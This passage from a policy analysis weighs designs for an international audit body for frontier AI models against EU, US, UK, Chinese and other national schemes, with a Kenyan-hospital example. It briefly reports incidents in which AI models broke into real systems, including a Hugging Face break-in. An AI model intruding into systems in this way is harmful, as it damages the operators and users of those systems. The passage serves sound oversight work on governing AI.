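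An audit body will hear far more about the AI models it wrongly fails than about those it wrongly passes. A developer whose model is wrongly failed loses sales, and it has lawyers and will complain. The hospitals that would have used the model also lose a useful tool. The people harmed by a wrongly passed model may be patients or a bank's customers who have never heard of the audit, and they may never learn what went wrong.

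Second tests reduce wrong failures, but at a cost. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, each audit is right 90% of the time, and a model fails for good only if a second, independent audit agrees:

| | Failed by the first audit | Failed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 50 dangerous models | 45 | About 40 |
| 950 safe models | 95 | About 10 |

After one audit, about two-thirds of the failing verdicts are wrong. If a second audit must confirm the first, only a fifth are wrong, but the number of dangerous models that pass rises from five to about ten. An appeal panel should therefore not overturn a finding just because a second team failed to reproduce it. If the first team has a transcript of the model completing a real attack, the panel should have to explain what was wrong with that evidence before overturning the finding. Meanwhile, temporary limits could apply only to the dangerous use, so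 that the hospitals could keep using the model to rank patients but disconnect it from their other systems.

### Who is liable for a mistake

Under WHO's rules, a patient harmed by a listed medicine has no claim against WHO. If an AI body copied this rule, an injured Kenyan patient would have to sue the hospital, the product's maker or the model's developer. That is reasonable as long as a clean audit does not protect the developer from such claims. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

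The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would also cover lawsuits from developers, such as one whose share price falls after an honest report. Auditors would be protected only if they reported faults responsibly and did not misuse confidential data, so a court could still decide later that an auditor had not met these conditions. Without waiting for a new law, developers could promise not to retaliate against testers.

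If the international body had immunity from national courts, a small fund, financed by a levy on developers, could compensate people harmed because the body ignored its own procedures. If the body wrongly failed a developer in an audit, it should at least publish a correction as prominent as the original finding.

### How long a result lasts

Under WHO's *Guidelines on the requalification of prequalified dossiers* (2010), a manufacturer submits a new quality review after five years, or earlier on request. Five years would be far too long for an AI model. Brundage and colleagues would tie each conclusion to stated conditions, such as the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and automatically downgrade the result when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change counts as material.

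Testers could run a short test after every update, and a large enough rise in the score would trigger a new audit. On a test of 200 independent tasks, chance alone can shift a score of around 60% or 70% by about nine percentage points between two versions, so a rise of ten points would be a reasonable trigger. Testers should compare each update with the version that auditors last examined. Otherwise, five updates that each add four points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering an audit.

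A model given new tools needs the same short test, because tools can greatly increase what it can do without changing its weights, and therefore their fingerprint. If the hospitals connect the model to their patient records, the product needs a new check even if the developer has changed nothing.

After a serious incident, such as a model breaking into a real system or the theft of a model's weights, the relevant part of the model's audit result should be suspended until auditors have investigated. They should also check other models with the same safeguards.

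An audit finding could expire after a set period. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a developer's management and safety culture once or twice a year. For a model in wide use, a finding could expire after six months, since testers may find better ways to bring out the model's abilities even if the model hasn't changed.

A public register should list an expired result as "awaiting review", not as a failure. Brundage and colleagues propose a live tracker of this kind, showing each developer's auditor and latest conclusions. A hospital could check the register as easily as a health ministry checks WHO's list.

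### Once the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain a copy, add tools or remove the safeguards. Measurements of the original file remain valid, but a finding that the safeguards work becomes nearly worthless. Auditors should therefore assess an open-weight model before release, with its safeguards off and after a serious attempt to retrain it for harm.

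WHO can arrange for manufacturers to recall batches of a medicine, but nobody can recall a downloaded file. If auditors find a critical fault after release, several measures can still limit the damage:

- Websites that host the file can remove it, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. This stops casual users more than determined ones.
- Auditors can privately warn the likely targets. Software makers can fix the holes that the model exploits, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders more carefully.
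- Testers can examine popular retrained copies and publish the fingerprints of those that buyers should avoid.
- Governments and buyers can insist on an audit before they accept the developer's next model.

Open weights do make a wrong finding easier to correct, because any capable laboratory can repeat the audit.

### The power to convene states

The leaders who signed the September call wanted an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify who would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold or what the states would do when they met.

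Developers usually know of a finding first, but have a commercial reason to delay reporting it. Their home government may want to keep the result secret, and a vote of member states would open the finding to negotiation. The WHO offers a better precedent, since its director-general can declare an international health emergency after hearing from an expert committee, without a vote of member states. Similarly, if two institutes from different countries measured a score above a published threshold, the head of the AI body could be obliged to call a meeting within, say, ten days, and member states would decide only how to respond.

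A score can trigger a meeting only if somebody reports it, so the power to convene is of little use for a closed model without a duty to notify. The body should also call a meeting only for the first model to cross each threshold. Rivals often catch up within months, and ministers would soon stop attending if the body called a meeting for every new model.

At a meeting, governments could share confidential findings, warn the operators of power grids and banks, and ask the developer to delay the release or make it gradual. The meeting could not give the developer orders, but governments could agree to apply the same conditions under their own laws. If the United States did not attend, the others could still coordinate their defences and purchasing.

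On 24 November 2026 António Guterres urged the Security Council to use the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to agree on safeguards and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel could explain the evidence and the Dialogue could host a meeting. But the Dialogue is open to every country, which makes it a poor place to discuss an unfixed security flaw, so a small closed session would have to come first.

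Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, states would achieve much more at a crisis meeting by agreeing on possible measures beforehand. For a model that can break into widely used software, they could agree in advance to ask for a 30-day delay while software makers fix the security flaws. Kenya would then need the fixes at the same time as richer countries, and help installing them.

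## How it compares with national audit and conformity-assessment schemes

Some governments already have powers over developers that an international audit body would probably never get. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to order a developer to withdraw a frontier model from its market, and in June the American government made Anthropic withdraw two of its models. But governments designed these schemes to protect their own people, and hardly any of the results reach countries like Kenya.

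### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the general-purpose models they are built on. The rules for "high-risk" systems resemble the EU's rules for lifts or toys. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage its risks, check its data, keep technical documents and logs, and make sure people can oversee the software. Before selling it, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and add the CE mark.

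Under the European Union's AI Act, the company often does the conformity assessment itself. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate, currently have a role in only one of the Act's eight listed areas of use, biometrics (such as face recognition). Hiring software therefore gets a first-party audit, done by the company itself. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives notified bodies a broader role than the regulation does, describing them as examining high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, education and health care.

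AI inside a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, follows that product's existing assessment procedure, which may involve an outside check by a notified body. Where the product's own law lets a manufacturer skip that check, the manufacturer can still do so if it applies official standards that cover all the AI requirements.

None of this applies yet. The July amendment moved the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. An international body would run into the same problem if states created it before agreeing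 on what to test.

Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, and their makers can keep selling new copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An AI product in a hospital can stay in use for years, so an international scheme with a similar exemption would not cover many of the products that patients encounter.

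Two details of the amendment would be useful to an international body. First, it gives notified bodies separate codes for the products, biometric systems and underlying AI technologies they are competent to assess. A laboratory might therefore be competent to assess medical devices but not the type of AI inside a particular device. Second, existing notified bodies for regulated products can assess AI under certain conditions during an 18-month transition, but have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

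Second, the EU has partly changed who chooses the auditor. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises many systems that developers build on their own models. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the work is poor. The developer still pays the notified body directly, whereas factories in the Gujarat trial neither chose nor paid their auditors. The EU's change also applies to very few systems, mainly biometric ones, because the AI Office does not generally supervise AI in regulated products.

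### Advanced models in the EU

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and reduce its "systemic" risks. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to do this.

The Code's safety chapter asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that looks for an evaluator early and finds nobody suitable. Because evaluators are scarce, developers may be able to use the second exception often. The developer also chooses the evaluator.

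The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access and evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

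So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

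A regulator can ask about an incident only if it knows that one has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office now has a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might help it learn of such incidents sooner.

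Staff are the main constraint. The unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The earlier example needed about 65 auditors for 30 audits a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The EU also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser for testing, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*, but advisers cannot replace staff who run tests every week.

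Pour Demain and two other nonprofits, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related criticism in a November letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This seems right. The AI Office has the legal power to carry out third-party audits but too few staff to do many.

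For the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model, the AI Office can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and appoint outside auditors to help. If a company refuses an inspection, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for the developer with a turnover of €10 billion. The Office must publish its decisions against companies, naming them and stating any penalties. Its inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, so if a developer keeps its training records in California, the Office can demand copies and penalise a refusal but cannot inspect the records on site.

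### American federal and state measures

The US government's review of AI models is formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but expressly did not require licensing. According to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

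The article fairly calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer can legally refuse the review, but it now knows that the government can keep a model off the market for weeks. The system lacks the protections of normal licensing, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

On 4 August officials met companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI to discuss the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it, but that the government does not plan to publish even the thresholds or the models it covers. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information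 on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, and some of them probably involve classified knowledge. But other countries cannot rely on a review without knowing what it covered.

Thirty days is also short. To fit the earlier example audit (12 people for eight weeks) into 30 days, the government would need about 22 people per model, and some tests take the same time however many people work on them.

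On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The accord has four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

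Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". In 2023, companies had already promised the Biden administration internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. That promise covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the companies meant it to last until regulation replaced it. Three years later they have also promised audits, but the regulation is still not in place.

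Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. For audits, the most important of these questions are who chooses the auditor and who sees a bad result. Under the agreement, a committee of the company's board will review progress reports on the company's controls. This could improve the company's behavior, but board members owe their duties to the company, and outsiders such as Kenyan hospitals would not see the reports.

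States have filled some of the gap. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess its risks. This encourages outside audits but doesn't require them, since a developer can comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. New York City has a stricter rule for a much narrower use. Since 2023, employers there can use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit.

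Courts may also bring out evidence auditors have not seen. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and if the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could obtain internal records. However, a lawsuit usually starts after the damage, and it covers one incident rather than the whole model.

### Plans for an American regulator

In the five weeks to mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the plans. All three men want independent testers to examine frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. They want the United States to lead, and want to regulate only the few most powerful models.

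They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release outright.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most of the schemes in this section concentrate on a model's release to customers, but this wait would apply to internal use, which can go on for months before release.

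The wait would also give auditors a realistic amount of time. The eight-week audit described earlier would just fit into 60 days. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took 78 days, so it would fit into 90 days but not 60. A developer would have to give auditors access on the first day, because delays in agreeing on terms would use up testing time.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large developers can afford audits that would bankrupt a small rival, and they could help write standards that suit their own methods. The risk is real, but it is a better reason to keep developers off the regulator's board and exempt weaker models than to have no regulator.

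An American regulator of this kind would make some international designs much easier to implement. ICAO can audit how the United States oversees aviation because the country has an aviation authority to examine. An international body that certified AI regulators would currently find a secret federal framework, a voluntary accord and some state laws in the United States, and would struggle to decide which of these to certify.

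### Britain, China, South Korea and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release but has no legal power to demand access, so it relies on developers' trust and its own skill. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. A country can therefore get deep access without a law if developers find its testers useful. But the developer can end the arrangement, and the American government could too, with an order like the one in June.

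Cavanaugh and Singer also say that a British "AI assurance" industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around the institute. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide evaluate frontier models full time, so nearly all of the 12,500 must do other work, and the industry's size is no reason to worry less about a shortage of auditors.

China requires approval before launch, but mainly to address a different danger. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Verma and colleagues describe the measures as centralised, focused on national security, and involving inspections as well as assessments.

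A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out how to assess a model. The provider, or an assessor it hires, samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The committee's list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values". Most other countries have no such test with a pass mark, but Chinese approval is little evidence of whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

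South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. The EU has a similar rule for foreign developers of general-purpose models. Such a rule gives the regulator someone to send questions and fines to, but it does not involve testing models. Kenya could adopt one even if it cannot test frontier models, although a developer might leave a small market instead of complying.

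Singapore has concentrated on finished products. In a 2025 pilot, it paired organisations that use AI with specialist testers, who examined each product in its actual setting. This approach could find the fault in how the Kenyan hospitals' product handles Swahili notes, which tests of the underlying model might miss. Participation is voluntary.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What triggers review | Who tests | Access | Legal force | What the public sees | Foreign developers |
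|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use or regulated product | The maker; sometimes a notified body | Technical documents, sometimes the system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | An entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Included if they sell in the EU |
| EU, advanced models | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office if it chooses | Documents, and the model on demand | Binding, with fines and withdrawal | Little beyond what developers publish | Included if they sell in the EU |
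| US, review before release | Secret | The federal government | The model, up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, though export controls add pressure | Almost nothing | Terms are secret |
| US, Joint Commitment | A company's signature | The company and independent auditors | No public right of access | None | Depends on the company | None have signed |
| California | More than 10^26 operations; strictest duties also depend on revenue | The developer; outsiders are optional | Whatever the developer gives | Binding, with fines | Safety framework and release reports | No exemption |
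| UK, AI Security Institute | An agreement with the developer | Government staff | Early access by agreement | None | Selected findings | Most of its best-known tests are of American models |
| China | A public service that can influence opinion | The provider or its assessor, then officials | Documents and the service | Binding before launch | Lists of registered services | Included if they serve the public in mainland China |

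The EU has the strongest formal powers over advanced models, and the United States has shown it can act fastest. Neither has a published system that requires an independent auditor to examine every frontier model before release.

### Which checks the hospitals' model has already had

Suppose the developer of the model used in the Kenyan hospitals has joined the American review, signed the Joint Commitment and the EU Code, and invited the British institute to test its models. It also sells the model in Europe, and whether EU law applies depends on where a developer sells its model. If the Irish data centres served only the Kenyan hospitals, their location alone would probably not bring the model under the AI Act.

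Five teams could then test whether the model can break into computers: the developer's own staff, American officials, British testers, an outside evaluator under the EU Code and an auditor under the Joint Commitment. If each spent 20 person-weeks on this, the total would be 100, slightly more than the 96 person-weeks for an entire audit in the earlier example. Some repetition is useful, because comparing results can expose errors. In the first joint test by national institutes, the teams found a testing mistake only because they compared their work. But these five teams may use different prompts and versions of the model, and no rule requires them to compare results.

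All five teams could miss the fault with Swahili notes, because no scheme in the table requires a test for it. If the maker of the patient-ranking product sold it in Ireland, the EU would probably treat it as medical-device software and a notified body would probably examine it, with the AI requirements included from August 2028. This would give Irish patients some protection that Kenyan patients using the same product would lack. But the assessors would look at how the product works for Irish patients, so they could miss the Swahili fault too.

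Kenya has no right to any of the results. The American review is secret, auditors under the Joint Commitment report within the company, and EU officials have to protect business secrets. Kenya can read what the developer publishes under California's law and whatever the British institute chooses to release. It could also require the developer's EU risk documents, or at least a summary of them, as a condition of purchase. That would be the easiest improvement Kenya could make now, though a single hospital network may not matter enough to the developer to get them.

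### What an international layer would add

An international audit system would help countries in Kenya's position most. It could give them a right to see audit results, and it could add tests that matter to them, such as tests in Swahili. The European, American and British schemes have no obvious reason to provide either.

A global audit system could also make results comparable. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls above the EU's threshold and below California's, while China looks at a service's influence on the public and the US federal threshold is secret. Even if every government reported honestly, a buyer could not compare the reports to tell which of two models was safer. With a common protocol, each government could still decide when to require a test, as long as the test was the same.

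It is harder for a national audit to be credible abroad, because foreign buyers know that the American and Chinese governments want their own companies to sell. These buyers would value a finding more if neither government had chosen the auditors. Developers might also value such a finding, especially those selling in countries that distrust their home government.

National schemes are much better at compelling developers to comply. The EU can fine a company, and the US Commerce Department can stop it from offering a model to foreigners, while an international body would need governments to act for it. Governments can also use classified knowledge in tests without showing it to rivals.

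National schemes respond faster in an emergency, but they don't always write rules faster. The American order in June, for example, needed no vote in Congress. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but has since delayed its requirements for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months. An international body could probably update a test faster than the EU can amend a law, if states let its technical staff make the change without a vote.

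### Whether it would duplicate or weaken national rules

Developers already face several overlapping tests, and an international audit could add another. More seriously, it could weaken the strongest national rules. States would have to agree on a minimum that the United States and other reluctant governments could accept. Developers would then argue that a model that had passed the international audit should not have to meet further EU requirements.

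Trade law could strengthen that argument. Since WTO rules favour international standards, the developer's government might claim that a stricter European test was an unnecessary barrier to trade. The EU might win the dispute, but the threat of one could make it more cautious.

States can reduce both risks through the wording of the agreement. They could describe the international requirements as a minimum and promise to accept each other's test data but not each other's decisions, as countries do for chemicals. The EU could then use a model's results from an international hacking test, run its own tests where it wanted more, and still refuse the model.

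The drafters could adapt a rule from the EU's July amendment, which lets the Commission limit an AI requirement where another EU product law already gives equal or better protection, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Under a similar rule, a national regulator could drop one of its own tests only after finding that the international test was at least as demanding. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer tests. It would not stop a government that wanted weaker rules, but such a government could weaken them even without an international body.

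Supporters of strong European rules seem to see an international body as compatible with them. The November letter that called for full enforcement of the AI Act also urged the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. The AI Office would have practical reasons to agree, because it has so few people to examine advanced models. It could use reliable test results from elsewhere and spend its time on what only it can do, such as demanding records from developers and ordering them to fix faults.
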